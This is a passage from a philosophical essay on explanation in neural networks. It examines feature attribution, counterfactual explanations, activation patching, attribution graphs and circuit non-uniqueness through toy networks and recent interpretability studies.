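The third input never changes the label. It can add at most 1 to the score, and a score of 1 is too low for "dense". Yet we used x₃ to calculate h₂, h₂ to calculate the score, and the score to derive the label, so x₃ = 1 appears in the derivation just as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 do. An accurate network can also have an input like x₃, although Erasmus and colleagues say that the complexity of accurate networks is not irrelevant in the way that a spell is.

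If we want to derive only the label, we can leave out x₃. Since h₂ is never negative, x₁ = x₂ = 1 guarantees a score of at least 2. Strevens recommends this sort of pruning. It fails if we derive the score and the label together, because x₃ = 3 would have given a score of 3. Every input is then necessary for the conclusion as a whole, although x₃ is irrelevant to the label. We therefore have to prune a separate derivation for each thing we want to explain.

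The derivation of a "not dense" label also omits the limits on which inputs the network can receive. For the input (1, 0, 1), h₁ is 0 and the score equals h₂. To show that x₃ made no difference, we need to know that h₂ cannot exceed 1, which is true only because x₃ cannot exceed 3. If x₃ were 4, h₂ would be 2 and the label would change to "dense". The weights do not include this limit, and the derivation includes only the input the network received.

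The score raises the problem of contrast, because it has only one derivation but its explanation depends on which other score we compare it with. The input (1, 1, 1) got 2 rather than 3 because x₃ was 1 and not 3. The other two inputs were already as high as they can go, so changing them could not have produced a 3. The score was 2 rather than 0 because x₁ and x₂ were both 1, and x₃ has nothing to do with it. To get a score of 1, we would have had to raise x₃ to 3 and also set x₁ or x₂ to 0, so explaining why the score was 2 rather than 1 requires all three inputs. The copper rod presented the same difficulty, but there we had to make sure that removing the pull would not alter the temperature, whereas in the network we can set each input separately.

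Some of the weights also have no effect on the output. For (1, 1, 1), h₂ is 0, so the weight that multiplies it could be 1,000 instead of 1 and the score would still be 2. The weight on h₁ does matter, but any value above 1 would have given the same label. ResNet-18 also replaces negative totals with zero. It uses each weight at many places in an image, so a weight has no effect on a classification if it multiplies zero at all of them. *Evaluating Explanations* adds that small changes to individual weights typically leave a network's performance unchanged. The list of 11 million weights does not show which of them could have been different without changing the classification.

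Beisbart draws a stricter lesson from Kyburg's example than Erasmus and colleagues do. He holds that an explanation must not contain any irrelevant information. A network may predict a thunderstorm by producing a long list of numbers, but many other lists would also have represented a thunderstorm. Much of what we need to derive the exact numbers is then irrelevant to why the network predicted a storm. By this standard, our derivation explains the score of 2 but not the label, because a score of 3 would have given the same label.

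The irrelevant premise can also mislead readers, as the spell could. Someone who reads the derivation as a list of reasons for the label may expect a different label when x₃ is 3, and none of the four steps shows that this expectation is wrong.

Still, the weights contain the information. We worked out the whole table from the formula and the permitted inputs, and the facts about relevance follow from them too. But these facts concern what happens across different inputs, so a derivation for one input does not include them. This suggests that someone could discover them by trying out inputs, without seeing the weights.

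Liu and Yang's main results support this. When Astra could only read the weights, it found the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights. On networks with 3,457 weights, it found the relationship in just one of three runs when two laboratory values raised the risk only together. Once it could run calculations, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. These included 12 runs in which it could not see the weights and could only feed in made-up patients and look at the predictions. The networks were small and trained on simulated data, so the result may not hold for a network the size of ResNet-18.

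Size makes the comparisons harder. With 256 possible shades for each pixel, the number of possible 200-by-200-pixel greyscale images is 256⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰, which has more than 96,000 digits. Nobody can draw up the table for the mammogram program, so anyone who asks why it labelled a scan "dense" has to choose which other images to compare the scan with.

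## What interpretability methods explain

Interpretability methods identify which inputs or internal parts of a learned system account for its behaviour. Researchers usually change something, run the network again and compare the results, and rarely derive an output from the weights. To see what such a comparison explains, we can ask which statement about the output is the explanandum, what it is contrasted with, how the researchers test whether a factor is relevant, and whether the finding holds for other inputs.

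### Dividing a score among the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for the network's score. (A "feature" here is an input, such as a pixel or a laboratory value.) SHAP, a widely used method, relies on a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. To apply it, we choose a baseline, which is a second input to compare with the actual one. Let v(S) be the score when the inputs in the set S have their actual values and the others have their baseline values. If N is the set of all n inputs, the share of input i is:

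```
φᵢ =    Σ      [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]
     S ⊆ N∖{i}
```

The last bracket is the change in the score when we switch input i from its baseline value to its actual value. This change can depend on which inputs we have already switched, so the formula averages it over every possible order.

The three-input network from the previous section has the score 2 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) + max(0, x₃ − 2), and its label is "dense" if the score is above 1. The input (1, 1, 1) scores 2. With (0, 0, 0) as the baseline, switching x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the score if we have already switched x₂, and adds nothing if we haven't. Each happens in half of the orders, so the share of x₁ is 1. The share of x₂ is also 1, and the share of x₃ is 0. Other baselines give different results:

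| Baseline | Score of baseline | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Share of x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 3) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| (1, 1, 3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The baseline therefore acts as the contrast. The first three rows agree with our earlier answers to why the score was 2 rather than 0, 1 or 3. The last row shows that "rather than 0" is still not specific enough, because the baseline (1, 0, 0) also scores 0, but x₁ already has its actual value there, so x₂ gets all the credit. People who use SHAP often average over a sample of baselines, in which case the contrast is the average score in the sample.

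The explanandum is the difference between two scores, but people can easily mistake it for the label. The input (1, 1, 3) scores 3, and with (0, 0, 0) as the baseline, each variable has a share of 1, even though x₃ never affects the label. If we instead let v(S) be 1 when the label is "dense" and 0 otherwise, the shares become ½, ½ and 0.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that methods that are complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves from such shares. This holds for any moderately rich class of models, including neural networks, and for common tasks such as working out how the output changes near a given input or what a person should change to get a different decision. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the two scores, and linear if adding two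 models' scores to make a new model also adds their shares. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the score's rate of change along a path from the baseline to the input.

We can see how this happens with two models that have a single input:

```
f(x) = x
g(x) = 3x − 4 × max(0, x − 1)
```

Models f and g both score 0 when x is 0 and 2 when x is 2. With 0 as the baseline, every complete method must therefore give x a share of 2 in both models. But if we raise x from 2 to 3, f rises to 3 and g falls to 1. Someone who knows only the share can't tell whether raising x would raise or lower the score.

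The shares in our table correctly answer questions about why the score differed from a baseline's score, so the theorems do not show that attributions always mislead. The mistake is to infer the answer to a different question from them. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first, because running the model repeatedly can then work better than a complex attribution method. For example, we can find out what happens to g when x rises to 3 by setting x to 3 and computing g.

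### The nearest input with a different output

Someone whose loan application fails may want to know what would have made it succeed. A counterfactual explanation describes the input closest to the original that would have produced a different output. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed these explanations in 2017, partly because a company can provide them without revealing how its model works.

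The explanandum here is the label, and the contrast is some other label. For the input (1, 1, 1), the nearest inputs that our network does not label "dense" are (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). Changing either x₁ or x₂ alone changes the label, so both are relevant. Neither counterfactual changes the idle x₃. But if we report only one counterfactual, we omit an input that matters just as much.

There can be many more ties. Suppose a bank's network approves applicants who meet at least ten of 20 conditions, and one applicant meets seven. Any three of the remaining 13 would have been enough, so there are 13 × 12 × 11 / 6 = 286 equally near inputs that would have succeeded. The bank could truthfully give her any of these as an explanation, including one that omits a condition it would rather not discuss. The general statement that the network refuses everyone who meets fewer than ten conditions covers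 all 286 cases and also applies to other applicants.

"Nearest" also depends on how we measure distance. Someone has to decide whether an extra £1,000 of income is a larger change than an extra year at the same address. For image classifiers, the nearest image with a different label often differs from the original by too little to see. Such an image may help an engineer make the classifier more robust, but a radiologist who asks why a scan was labelled "dense" rather than "fatty" has in mind a scan that looks different.

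Methods that use only inputs and outputs also can't deal with pre-emption. Consider two networks whose inputs are each 0 or 1:

```
First network:    a = x₁                 b = max(0, x₂ − x₁)    y = a + b
Second network:   a = max(0, x₁ − x₂)    b = x₂                 y = a + b
```

In both networks, y is 1 if at least one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 1), the nearest input with a different output is (0, 0), and with that baseline each input has a Shapley share of ½. But the first network's output comes entirely from unit a, and unit b would have produced the same output if x₁ had been 0. In the second network it is the other way round. In the first network x₂ is therefore like Jones's arsenic, but a list of inputs and outputs can't show this because it is the same for both networks.

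### Copying activations from one run to another

With activation patching, researchers intervene inside the network. An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that an internal part produces on a given run. A common test uses a language model and two prompts:

- Clean: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- Altered: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"

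The model should continue the first prompt with "Mary" and the second with "John". Let d be its score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". We run both prompts and store the activations. Then we run the altered prompt again, but replace the activation of one internal part with the one it had on the clean prompt. The effect of that part is:

```
share restored = (d_patched − d_altered) / (d_clean − d_altered)
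```

Suppose d is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the altered one, and copying one activation raises d on the altered prompt to 1. The share restored is (1 + 3) / (3 + 3), or about 0.67. If the activation was the same in both runs, copying it changes nothing, so the share is 0.

The two prompts differ only in which name comes twice, so comparing them tests why the model preferred "Mary" to "John". The test will miss any part that makes the model produce a name rather than some other word, however important, because that part behaves the same way on both prompts. Lipton's Difference Condition likewise excludes shared causes. To find the part that produces names, we could replace "gave a drink to" with "picked up a large", so that the next word should be an object instead of a name.

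*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used such prompts to compare six small language models that perform equally well, choosing the right name in 98.9% to 99.8% of cases. The models have the same architecture. One is OpenAI's GPT-2 small, and other researchers trained the remaining five with a single recipe, varying only the random seed. The study examined attention heads, which are parts of a language model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. In each model, He and colleagues took the 14 most influential heads and tried all 16,384 sets of them on 2,048 pairs of prompts. They counted a set as sufficient if copying its outputs at the last word made the model prefer the other prompt's answer in more than 90% of the pairs.

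GPT-2 small needed three heads, and each of the other five models needed two. When He and colleagues raised the threshold to 95%, some of the five needed two heads and others three, although they differed only in their seeds. The number of heads depends on the model and on how reliable a set has to be. The explanandum is now a success rate over many sentences of one form, and a sufficient set may fail on any particular sentence. Because the researchers replaced outputs only at the last word, their result does not show how the model found the repeated name earlier in the sentence.

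He and colleagues tested seven larger models, with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They claimed in advance that some set of heads, no larger than a stated size, would be sufficient at a given threshold. They then ran new interventions until the evidence met a 5% limit on false claims, and confirmed 220 of 223 claims. Three models of one family recalled countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the smallest and the largest needed exactly three heads and the middle one exactly two.

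Researchers usually estimate a success rate from one batch of prompts and base their claim on that estimate. A study by He and colleagues found that when a claim is false by half a percentage point, researchers using this procedure assert it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. A result from a few dozen prompts may therefore be correct for those prompts but wrong about the model's general behaviour.

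### Attribution graphs

Patching shows which parts carry a difference but not what information they carry. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a method for tracing the steps between a prompt and the next word. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how they build an attribution graph:

1. They train a replacement for parts of the model. It consists of many "features", internal units of which only a few are active at a time, and these are often easier to interpret than the original units.
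2. For one prompt, they add corrections so that the replacement reproduces the original activations exactly. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on each earlier word.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its activation by the weight of the connection.
4. They remove features and connections with little influence on the output, and group the remaining features by hand.

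Matching the original model's output doesn't show that the replacement uses the same mechanism, because even a poor replacement would give the exact output once all its errors were corrected. Without corrections, the largest replacement for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next word as the original on only 50% of a varied set of prompts, which excluded cases where the original predicted the next word wrongly or easily. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervening in the original model.

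*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might have worked out the state first. According to the graph, it did both, with one path running from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another going directly from Dallas to Austin.

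The researchers then suppressed groups of features in the original model. Suppressing the features for Dallas weakened the features for Texas, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that lead it to name a capital, the model answered with something other than a capital. When they replaced the features for Texas with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". We can use these experiments to answer different contrastive questions. The features for Texas help explain why the model answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", while the features for naming a capital help explain why it answered "Austin" rather than a word that is not a capital.

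Suppressing features does not always change a model's answer as predicted. To add 36 and 59, the model appears to work out the last digit along one path and the approximate size of the sum along another. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The experiment is better evidence for separate paths than for any exact account of how the model computes the last digit.

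Across many graphs, the influence of one feature on another had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. This is good evidence that the graphs contain information about the mechanism, but the replacement model and the original respond less alike as the effects of an intervention pass through more layers. Some checks also can't fail, because the researchers hold activations fixed over a range of layers, which guarantees the predicted effects within that range. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on the effects on the model's final output.

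Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The share of the model's computation that has an explanation may be much smaller. They add that even their successful cases cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved, and that the published cases are a biased sample.

The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they explain an output only if we take as given which words the model attended to. When the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by affecting where the model attends. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later added an account of attention patterns to the graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

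An attribution graph describes how a model processes one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, and do not claim that it operates elsewhere. Ameisen and colleagues examined connections between features over all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that most made sense as steps in the calculation. Across all kinds of text, however, many of the strongest connections link features that are never active together, so those connections do not affect what the model does.

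### Several mechanisms for one network

*Evaluating Explanations* opens with a case in which two teams gave apparently valid accounts of how the same network performs an algorithmic task, but proposed incompatible mechanisms. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, give a reason to doubt that more careful testing would show one team was wrong.

They trained very small networks so that they could examine every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. We can build XOR from simpler logical steps in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, or checking whether the first is 1 without the second or the second without the first. The question is which method this network used, and where.

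Méloux and colleagues first ran every possible part of the network with the rest removed, and found 85 parts, or circuits, that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the units in each circuit as logical steps consistent with their activations, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit. In a second approach, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for units whose states matched an algorithm's steps under every intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

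Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number of candidates, but only up to four functions. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

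Some of these candidates differ only in how they describe the same facts. Suppose a unit adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its output is 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes whether at least one input is 1 if we count any output above 0 as "on", and whether both are 1 if we count only 2 as "on". Both descriptions are true of the unit, and both can fit the whole network if other units supply the distinction that each description leaves out.

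The test of circuits is also weak, because a circuit that can compute XOR by itself need not have produced the output when the whole network ran. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, which would require a causal reason for every part the circuit leaves out. But their search for matching algorithms already used interventions on the whole network, and more than one algorithm still passed. They found that choosing the smallest circuit does not narrow the candidates to one either.

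Their networks are tiny, and the result may not hold for language models in the same form. Still, it adds to the finding of He and colleagues, who show that we can't infer a network's mechanism from its behaviour, because networks with the same behaviour differ inside. Méloux and colleagues show that we may not find a unique mechanism even with complete access to a single network. We can still use any of the candidates that passed to predict the network's output or to control it in the ways tested, and Méloux and colleagues allow that this may be all we need.

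### Which method answers which question

| Method | Explanandum | Contrast | Test of relevance | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A difference in score | The baseline | Replace inputs with baseline values | One input and baseline |
| Counterfactual explanation | A label | The nearest input with another label | Change inputs until the label changes | One input |
| Activation patching | A preference for one answer over another | The altered prompt | Copy activations between runs | The pairs of prompts tested |
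| Attribution graph | The next word | Whatever the intervention produces instead | Calculate influences, then intervene in the original model | One prompt |

An applicant who wants a different decision needs a counterfactual explanation. An engineer who wants to know which part of a model to repair needs activation patching, and an attribution graph may help if the engineer also wants to know what that part does.

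Other methods yield only a correlation or a description. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. If a probe can predict from the activations whether a sentence is in the past tense, the activations contain that information. But the network may never use it, so the probe alone doesn't explain an output, just as a barometer doesn't explain a storm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for activations to represent a property. The activations must correlate with the property, the network must use them, and it must be possible to change them so that the network treats an input as having the property when it doesn't. Training a probe tests only the first condition, and researchers have to intervene on the activations to test the other two.

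The same applies to labels for features. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it. If these are mainly about Texas, "Texas" is a good description of when the feature is active, but we have to suppress or replace the feature to learn whether it affects the model's answer. *Evaluating Explanations* compares cataloguing a model's features with naming all the species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how they evolved or interact.

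### Mechanisms with and without laws

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that meet four conditions. An explanation must be about the network itself, not the larger software system that uses it, and it must refer to real entities in the network. It must also trace a continuous causal chain from the input to the output, and make predictions that could turn out false.

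Feature attribution and counterfactual explanations do not meet these conditions, because neither traces a chain inside the network. Patching finds links in the chain. Attribution graphs trace more of it, but the corrections and the fixed attention patterns leave gaps.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast causal chains with explanations that merely cite general laws. In *Evaluating Explanations*, they still count lawfulness, meaning an appeal to general laws or universal principles about neural networks, as a virtue, though they don't require it. When choosing between valid explanations, they give more weight to simplicity, success with new data and being hard to alter without loss. They rate current work on both features and circuits as poor on lawfulness, because researchers mostly study one circuit at a time and have few principles for predicting which circuits a network will develop. The results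 of He and colleagues show how hard it would be to find such principles, since a law about how language models choose between "Mary" and "John" would have to allow for models that need two heads and models that need three.

This role for laws is sensible, since the experiment with Texas and California helps explain why the model answered "Austin" even though nobody can state a law about such answers. But the four conditions don't exclude irrelevant premises. A complete record of our three-input network's calculation refers to real parts, traces every step and makes testable predictions, but it also includes the irrelevant input x₃.

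Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a further standard, explanatory faithfulness, which requires an explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's activations at each layer. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the outputs match. The further standard would distinguish our two networks, which have the same outputs. However, the complete record matches the activations perfectly, so faithfulness gives us no reason to leave x₃ out. For that we need simplicity and a decision about how precise the explanation has to be. They accept that the right precision depends on what the person wants to do with the explanation. They also hold that each network has an ideal explanation in terms of the structures it has learned. The many readings of the XOR network are a problem for this view unless a fuller standard can rank them.

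The method that *Evaluating Explanations* finds most promising, compact proofs, returns to deduction. Researchers turn an explanation into a proof that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy over a range of inputs. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof, a higher guaranteed accuracy, or both. For our network, suppose we want to prove that the label is "dense" exactly when x₁ and x₂ are both 1. We could check all 16 inputs. Or we could argue as follows:

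1. The term max(0, x₃ − 2) is never below 0 or above 1, because x₃ is at most 3.
2. If x₁ and x₂ are both 1, the score is at least 2, so the label is "dense".
3. Otherwise the score is at most 1, so the label is "not dense".

Unlike the derivation for (1, 1, 1), this argument covers every permitted input, so it shows that the value of x₃ makes no difference. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees of this kind for much larger models.

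Páez, who denied that the derivation from weights is a DN explanation, wants researchers to aim for understanding, as his chapter's subtitle, "A Plea for Understandable AI", suggests. He would rather judge the products of this research by whether they help people understand a system than call them explanations. One advantage of this view is that it allows useful simplifications. A rule of thumb that predicts a network's decisions 95% of the time may help a doctor more than an exact account of its circuits, even if nothing in the network corresponds to the rule. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would not count such a rule as a mechanistic explanation, because it does not refer to real parts of the network.

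But people can be wrong about whether they understand something, as a reader of the derivation for (1, 1, 1) would be if she thought x₃ mattered to the label. To find out whether she understands the network, we have to ask her to predict what it does in other cases, and she will do well only if she knows which inputs are relevant. So we can't avoid the question of relevance by aiming for understanding instead of explanation.

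Predicting a network's outputs isn't enough to explain them either. Someone who knows that both of our two-unit networks output 1 when at least one input is 1 can predict all their outputs, but not what would happen if unit a failed. With the input (1, 1), the first network's output would fall to 0 and the second's would stay at 1.
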